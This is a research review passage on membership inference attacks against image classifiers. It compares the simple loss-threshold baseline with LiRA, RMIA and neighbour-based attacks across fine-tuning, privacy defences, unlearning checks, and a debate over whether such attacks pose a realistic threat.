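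The loss threshold uses the same losses but misses most of this difference at low FPRs. On CIFAR-10, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is about 0.1% for all three kinds of target, while LiRA's ranges from 10.3% down to 0.5%. A developer who ran only the simpler attack could not tell the leakiest model from the safest by this measure. The loss threshold's AUC falls only slightly across the targets, from 0.600 to 0.531.

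Better training therefore removes most of the loss threshold's average success, and it already had no success at low FPRs. On the pre-trained CIFAR-10 targets, with a prior of 10% and the best possible threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, its precision is about 11%, so an image it flags is hardly more likely to be a member than one picked at random.

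## How the loss threshold became the baseline, and what it is good for in 2026

In their 2026 re-evaluation of LiRA, Jebreel and Sánchez found that the loss threshold did little or no better than guessing at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, but they still reported its results beside LiRA's. Most of the comparisons described so far do the same. Researchers keep the attack because it takes little compute, is repeatable, and gives them a baseline for more elaborate attacks.

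### Why researchers keep it in their comparisons

The critical review by Jebreel and colleagues grades the cost of 13 attacks by three factors, of which the number of extra models matters most:

| Factor | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models the attacker trains | None | One | Two or more |
| How the attack reaches a decision | A simple rule, such as a threshold | A simple classifier | A deep neural network |
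| Queries per image | Up to 100 | 101 to 500 | More than 500 |

Eight of the 13 attacks require a lot of resources overall, and three require a moderate amount. Only the loss threshold and the threshold on the highest probability from *ML-Leaks* require few. According to Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, an attacker using the loss threshold needs only data from a similar source, whereas one using LiRA must also know the target's architecture and training settings.

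Another reason is the link to overfitting that Yeom and colleagues proved. Their theorem covers only the bounded-loss rule, and no equally simple formula exists for a threshold on cross-entropy loss. But both rules exploit the same difference in loss between members and non-members, so a developer who sees the threshold attack succeed has a good idea of the cause and can try to reduce overfitting.

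Many later attacks also turn back into the loss threshold if their estimate for each image is replaced by a constant. In the score of Sablayrolles and colleagues, τ(z) minus the loss, a constant τ leaves only the loss to rank the images. The same is true of the calibrated score if the reference models' average loss is the same for every image. It is even true of LiRA, under one condition. Suppose its "in" and "out" curves have the same variance σ², and their means μ_in and μ_out are the same for all images, with μ_in the larger. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

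ln Λ = (μ_in − μ_out) / σ² · (φ − (μ_in + μ_out) / 2)

This rises steadily with φ, and φ rises as the loss falls, so LiRA would rank the images exactly as the loss does. So if an attack beats the loss threshold on the same target models, the difference measures the value of treating each image separately, plus any refinements such as extra queries.

The loss threshold also gives repeatable results. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a study of six attacks, including LiRA, that compared which examples each attack flagged in different runs. At an FPR of 0.1%, less than 40% of the examples flagged by either of two runs were flagged by both. Only the loss threshold was consistent. This is partly true by definition, because an attack that trains no models has no randomness of its own and gives the same results for the same target and threshold. Those results can be repeatable without being accurate, as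 when a threshold flags members and non-members at equal rates.

### From main attack to point of comparison

In 2019, researchers could still use the loss threshold as a study's main attack. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) examined image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small, misleading changes. They suspected that this training makes a model leak more about its training data.

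For most of their tests, they used a loss threshold, stated as a threshold on the probability of the true class. They chose it for its "simplicity and effectiveness", citing Yeom and colleagues, and set it to the value that worked best on the target itself. They also tried a second attack, which alters the image adversarially before applying the threshold. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows, with the gap attack calculated from the accuracies:

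| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Gap attack (calculated) | Threshold on the original image | Threshold on the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 52.5% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| PGD-based adversarial | 87.3% | 56.4% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Distributional adversarial | 90.1% | 55.0% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| Difference-based adversarial | 88.0% | 55.8% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

The simple loss-threshold attack was enough to show that all three robust training methods increased leakage. The larger accuracy gap explains only a small part of the increase. With PGD-based training, which uses only altered images, the gap attack gains about 4 points over ordinary training, while the loss-threshold attack gains more than 17.

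The study also found that about 23% of both the training and the test images had a loss of exactly zero on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The attack therefore had a minimum false positive rate of about 23%. It also had a minimum on the shopping records of Jayaraman and colleagues. This did not matter to Song and colleagues, who measured accuracy, but this minimum became the main objection to the attack two years later, when Carlini and colleagues made low false positive rates the standard.

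By January 2026, the paper by Yeom and colleagues had 1,751 citations on Google Scholar. Among the attack papers in the review by Jebreel and colleagues, only Shokri's had more, with 7,083. Citations are a rough guide to how often researchers run the attack, since many papers cite Yeom only for the definition of advantage or the theorem on overfitting.

Software libraries have made both simple and advanced attacks easier to run. Bai and colleagues adapted their code for Attack P, the loss threshold set on known non-members, from ML Privacy Meter, and their code for LiRA from the repository of TensorFlow Privacy, a Google library. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta library that includes LiRA, RMIA and a calibrated attack that takes less compute. They name ML Privacy Meter as one of the two main open-source libraries for privacy auditing.

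The *PrivacyGuard* paper demonstrates LiRA and RMIA on CIFAR-10 but has no simple baseline. The target classified 96.9% of its training images and 84.8% of new ones correctly, so the gap attack should have a balanced accuracy of about 56.0%. This can be set beside the published results:

| Attack | Shadow models | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack (calculated) | 0 | 56.0% | 0.560 |
| Offline LiRA | 7, of which about half serve each image | 52.4% | 0.530 |
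| RMIA, default setting | 3 | 56.4% | 0.567 |
| Full LiRA | 7 | 57.4% | 0.607 |

On these two measures, checking whether the prediction is correct would beat offline LiRA and nearly match RMIA. LiRA needs far more than seven shadow models to work well, and neither attack is designed mainly for average accuracy. But a user who saw only the offline LiRA result would underestimate what an attacker could learn with a single query. A baseline row would have shown this with very little extra work.

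Some recent papers on image classifiers do not compare their attacks with the loss threshold. *LeakBoost*, for example, describes an attack that starts from random noise and adjusts it until the network's internal activations resemble those for the image under test. It then passes the resulting image to an existing white-box attack. The paper compares this attack with four other white-box attacks, but not with the loss threshold or LiRA.

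At an FPR of 1% on CIFAR-10, the four attacks found between 0.8% and 1.3% of members across four types of network, while random guessing would find 1%. LeakBoost found 20.2% on AlexNet and 11.8% on a small vision transformer, which are large gains. But on a ResNet-18 it found only 0.95%, and its AUC of 0.530 was lower than those of the other four attacks. Jebreel and Sánchez measured an AUC of 0.600 for the plain loss threshold on their own ResNet-18 networks. The two sets of networks were trained differently, so this does not prove that the loss threshold would have done better, and the question remains open because the LeakBoost comparison omitted it.

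### The loss threshold beside LiRA on fine-tuned models

Many developers now start from a pre-trained network and fine-tune it, training it further on a small set of their own images. Bai and colleagues compared attacks on fine-tuned versions of two networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They fine-tuned both networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of microscope images of tissue, and varied the number of images per class.

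Their version of the loss threshold was Attack P, and LiRA had 64 shadow models with the same training settings as the target. The table gives the median true positive rate (TPR) for ViT-B/16 when only the last layer was trainable:

| Dataset | Images per class | Loss threshold, 1% FPR | LiRA, 1% FPR | Loss threshold, 10% FPR | LiRA, 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 33% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
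| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 2% | 42% | 14% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 1% | 19% | 11% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 2% | 12% | 13% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| PatchCamelyon | 256 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| PatchCamelyon | 65,536 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The loss threshold finds nearly every member at an FPR of 10% when the model is trained on eight images per class, but neither it nor LiRA does better than chance with 65,536 images per class. Their results differ between these sizes, where many real projects with a few hundred images per class would fall. With 256 images per class on CIFAR-100, the loss threshold is practically at chance, while LiRA finds 19% of members at an FPR of 1%. The smallest datasets contain only a few hundred images, so their rates at 1% FPR depend on a handful of false positives.

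The choice of attack can also affect advice to developers. In Bai and colleagues' results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 1,024 images per class, LiRA found 14% of members at an FPR of 1% when developers fine-tuned the whole network, but only 6% when they trained the last layer and small added components called FiLM adapters. The loss threshold found 1% in both cases, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the difference. Bai and colleagues conclude that the strongest attacks do about equally well whichever parts of the network developers fine-tune, so developers can choose the method that gives the best accuracy, but these LiRA figures do not support that when all the weights are trainable.

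LiRA also misses some leakage. On PatchCamelyon with 16,384 images per class, LiRA performed at chance, with a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 1%, while the Inverse Hessian Attack of Suri and colleagues reached a TPR of 5%. The Inverse Hessian Attack's results varied widely between repeats, and an outsider would rarely have the access it needs. Still, Bai and colleagues conclude that no single attack measures all the leakage from fine-tuned models.

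### Why passing a weak test says little

A simple baseline can refute a claim that a model is safe, as Song and Mittal's thresholds did for MemGuard, because a successful attack proves that the model leaks at least as much as the attack reveals. A failed attack doesn't confirm the claim, since another attack might still succeed.

In the 2019 study, for example, the plain threshold was right 57.1% of the time on Fashion-MNIST against the ordinary network and 58.3% against the one with PGD-based training. Judged by this attack alone, the robust training barely reduced privacy. But the attack on altered images was right 64.5% of the time against the same robust network.

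In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) compare simple and strong attacks on models with defences. They consider an auditor who has only one trained model and cannot train shadow models. They say existing methods for this situation rely on a global loss threshold or similarly simple rules. Their baseline is one of these methods, an audit method by Steinke and colleagues.

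Their own attack keeps the formula of offline LiRA but replaces the shadow models with similar images:

1. The auditor finds or generates "neighbours" of the image under test, either by picking similar images of the same class from the test set or by using an image generator to create variations.
2. The auditor queries the target on each neighbour and computes φ, the same transformed probability that LiRA uses.
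3. The mean and variance of these values replace those of the "out" models.
4. The auditor checks whether the target's φ on the image itself is unusually high by comparison.

If every image had the same neighbours, the attack would again use a global threshold. Choosing neighbours at the right distance is difficult. If a neighbour is too different, it is a poor guide to how hard the image is. If it is too similar to a member, the model's memory of that member also raises the neighbour's φ, and the difference disappears. To reduce this problem, the strongest version queries the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it has memorised much. An internal auditor can save such copies, but an outsider normally cannot get them.

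Rita and colleagues tested 500 images whose labels they had deliberately changed to wrong ones, using 64 models for each setting. RelaxLoss is a defence that keeps the training loss from falling as far as it normally would. DP-SGD is the standard algorithm for differentially private training. The table gives the TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Defence | One-run baseline | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
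|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

RelaxLoss reduces the share of exposed members by 95% when measured with the baseline, but by only 29% when measured with LiRA, which can still identify more than two thirds of the members. The defence makes members' losses less extreme, which defeats a simple score, but the loss on many images is still clearly lower than it would be if the model had not been trained on them. The pattern is similar on CINIC-10, where RelaxLoss cuts the baseline's TPR from 22.9% to 11.0% but LiRA's only from 91.3% to 78.5%.

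The results for the neighbour attack are somewhat optimistic, because Rita and colleagues report the best score across several settings of the image generator and pick the saved copy of the model that reveals the most about its training data. This does not affect the contrast between the baseline and LiRA.

The wrong labels probably explain why the baseline does so well without a defence, even though the loss threshold found practically no members at this FPR in other experiments. A model that was not trained on a picture of a dog with the label "truck" will normally have a high loss on it. Few non-members then have a low loss, which makes a low loss strong evidence of membership. On CIFAR-100 without a defence, the baseline found 99.3% of members, about as many as LiRA. A developer can therefore make simple scores much more useful by planting mislabelled images in the training set, but the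 result then measures how much the model leaks about those images, which is likely to be far more than it leaks about a typical one.

The same problem affects estimates of ε for differentially private training. An auditor can use an attack's success to estimate the smallest ε that would allow it. On the CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, this estimate was 1.29 with the baseline and 2.99 with LiRA. These values limit the likelihood ratio to about 3.6 and 20, so the weaker attack makes the training look much more private.

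The experiments follow the set-up in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024). The paper recommends testing defences on models accurate enough to be useful, since a defence can easily look good if it ruins the classifier.

A similar problem arises in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training images from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often check the result by testing whether an attack still identifies those images as members. Bai and colleagues report that Hayes and colleagues (2025) found that weaker attacks make existing unlearning methods look more protective than they are.

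A global threshold could mislead when used to test unlearning, as an invented example shows. An unusual image has a loss of 0.01 before unlearning and 0.5 afterwards, while models that never saw it have a loss of about 2.0. With a threshold of 0.1, the attack classifies the image as a non-member after unlearning, so the unlearning seems to have worked. A calibrated attack would compare 0.5 with 2.0 and still detect a trace of the image. Conversely, if an easy image has a loss of 0.02 on every model, the threshold attack will still classify it as a member after perfect unlearning.

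The right comparison depends on what a researcher is testing. A new attack should at least beat the loss threshold, since otherwise its extra models or queries gain nothing. But at a very low false-positive rate, the loss threshold barely beats random guessing, so showing that an attack is strong also requires comparing it with the best existing attacks. Rita and colleagues call LiRA the "primary benchmark" for modern methods. For a defence or an unlearning method, the most important test is the strongest available attack, which should take the defence into account.

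### Whether the attacks are a real threat

The review by Jebreel and colleagues questions whether even the strongest attacks matter in practice. It sets five conditions, all of which must hold before an attack counts as a genuine threat to privacy:

- **C0, sensitive disclosure:** The training set covers the whole population in question. No two records match in everything the attacker knows but differ in the confidential attribute. The attacker's assumed knowledge is also plausible.
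- **C1, no overfitting:** The target's accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data.
- **C2, a competitive model:** The target's accuracy on new data is at most 5% below the best published result.
- **C3, reliability:** The attack identifies some members at an FPR near zero, with a precision of at least 95% when one example in ten is a member.
- **C4, feasibility:** The computational cost is reasonable for a likely attacker.

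The review applies conditions C1 to C4 to 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset. Only 37 have enough information to check for overfitting, and 10 of those pass. Of the 50 with a known test accuracy, 12 used a competitive model. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61. No combination met all four conditions, and only two met three, both on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. One of these two attacks had perfect precision but identified only one member.

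The loss threshold passes C4 and fails C3 on every dataset. Even on CIFAR-100, where it did best, its precision would fall from 87% to about 44% if one image in ten were a member.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that developers who use it to measure risk may sacrifice accuracy for protection they do not need. They argue that in medicine even a 1% loss of performance can have serious consequences. They advise developers to check first whether the data meet C0. If not, developers should avoid defences that reduce accuracy. If so, they should change the problematic data, for example by training on only a sample of the population, and prevent overfitting. Jebreel and colleagues also suggest that regulators could relax their requirements.

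The criticism of past experiments is well founded. Researchers often train the target on only half of a dataset, which makes it overfit more than training it on all the data would. But when a target fails to meet C1 or C2, the attack might still work on a better one. Testing that requires new experiments, such as the later ones by Jebreel and Sánchez.

Those experiments partly support the verdict. On the pre-trained CIFAR-10 networks, which easily meet C1 and C2, LiRA's best precision was below the required 95%. On the regularised networks trained from scratch, LiRA was precise enough to pass C3, but the networks' accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below what C2 requires. They therefore count as unrealistic targets, although many developers would be content with such a model.

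C4 also depends on a questionable rule that any attack using two or more extra models counts as computationally demanding, even if each model takes only minutes to train, as on CIFAR. When developers fine-tune only the last layer of a public network, as in some of Bai and colleagues' experiments, an attacker needs to train only the last layer of each shadow model. The objection to extra models is much stronger for a very large network trained from scratch.

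The most doubtful condition is C0. Jebreel and colleagues argue that if the training set covers only part of a population, a person can plausibly deny being a member, because someone else might share everything the attacker knows about them. If it covers everyone, membership is already known and the attack is pointless. On this reasoning, no attack could be a threat, however accurate.

The argument works for a record with a few common attributes, such as age and postcode. It is much weaker for images, because an attacker who has someone's chest X-ray has thousands of pixel values that practically nobody else shares. Any doubt then comes from the attack's own errors, which C3 already covers. Membership in a training set of cancer patients also reveals the diagnosis even if the set doesn't include every such patient, and the review accepts that membership can be sensitive in such a setting.

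A more general reply is that an audit may assume a stronger attacker than the model is likely to face. A developer who tests a model before release does not know what data, computing power or methods a future attacker will have, and cannot recall the model once others have downloaded it. Several of the studies above take this approach. Song and colleagues chose the best threshold for each target to measure the worst case. *LeakBoost* defends white-box access partly on the grounds that it sets an upper limit on leakage, and Rita and colleagues use saved copies of the model that only an insider would have.

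Jebreel and Sánchez accept that LiRA's usual test conditions can define a worst case, but argue that they overstate realistic leakage. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers say whether they are estimating worst-case or realistic leakage. A strong audit that finds little leakage gives some reassurance about weaker attackers. If the audit does find a leak, the developer still has to judge whether anyone outside could exploit it before adopting a defence.

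European data protection law gives some support to both sides. Jebreel and colleagues cite Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation, under which an assessment should consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost. Melis and colleagues cite Article 35, which requires organisations to assess the impact of processing personal data, as a reason to run these attacks during development.
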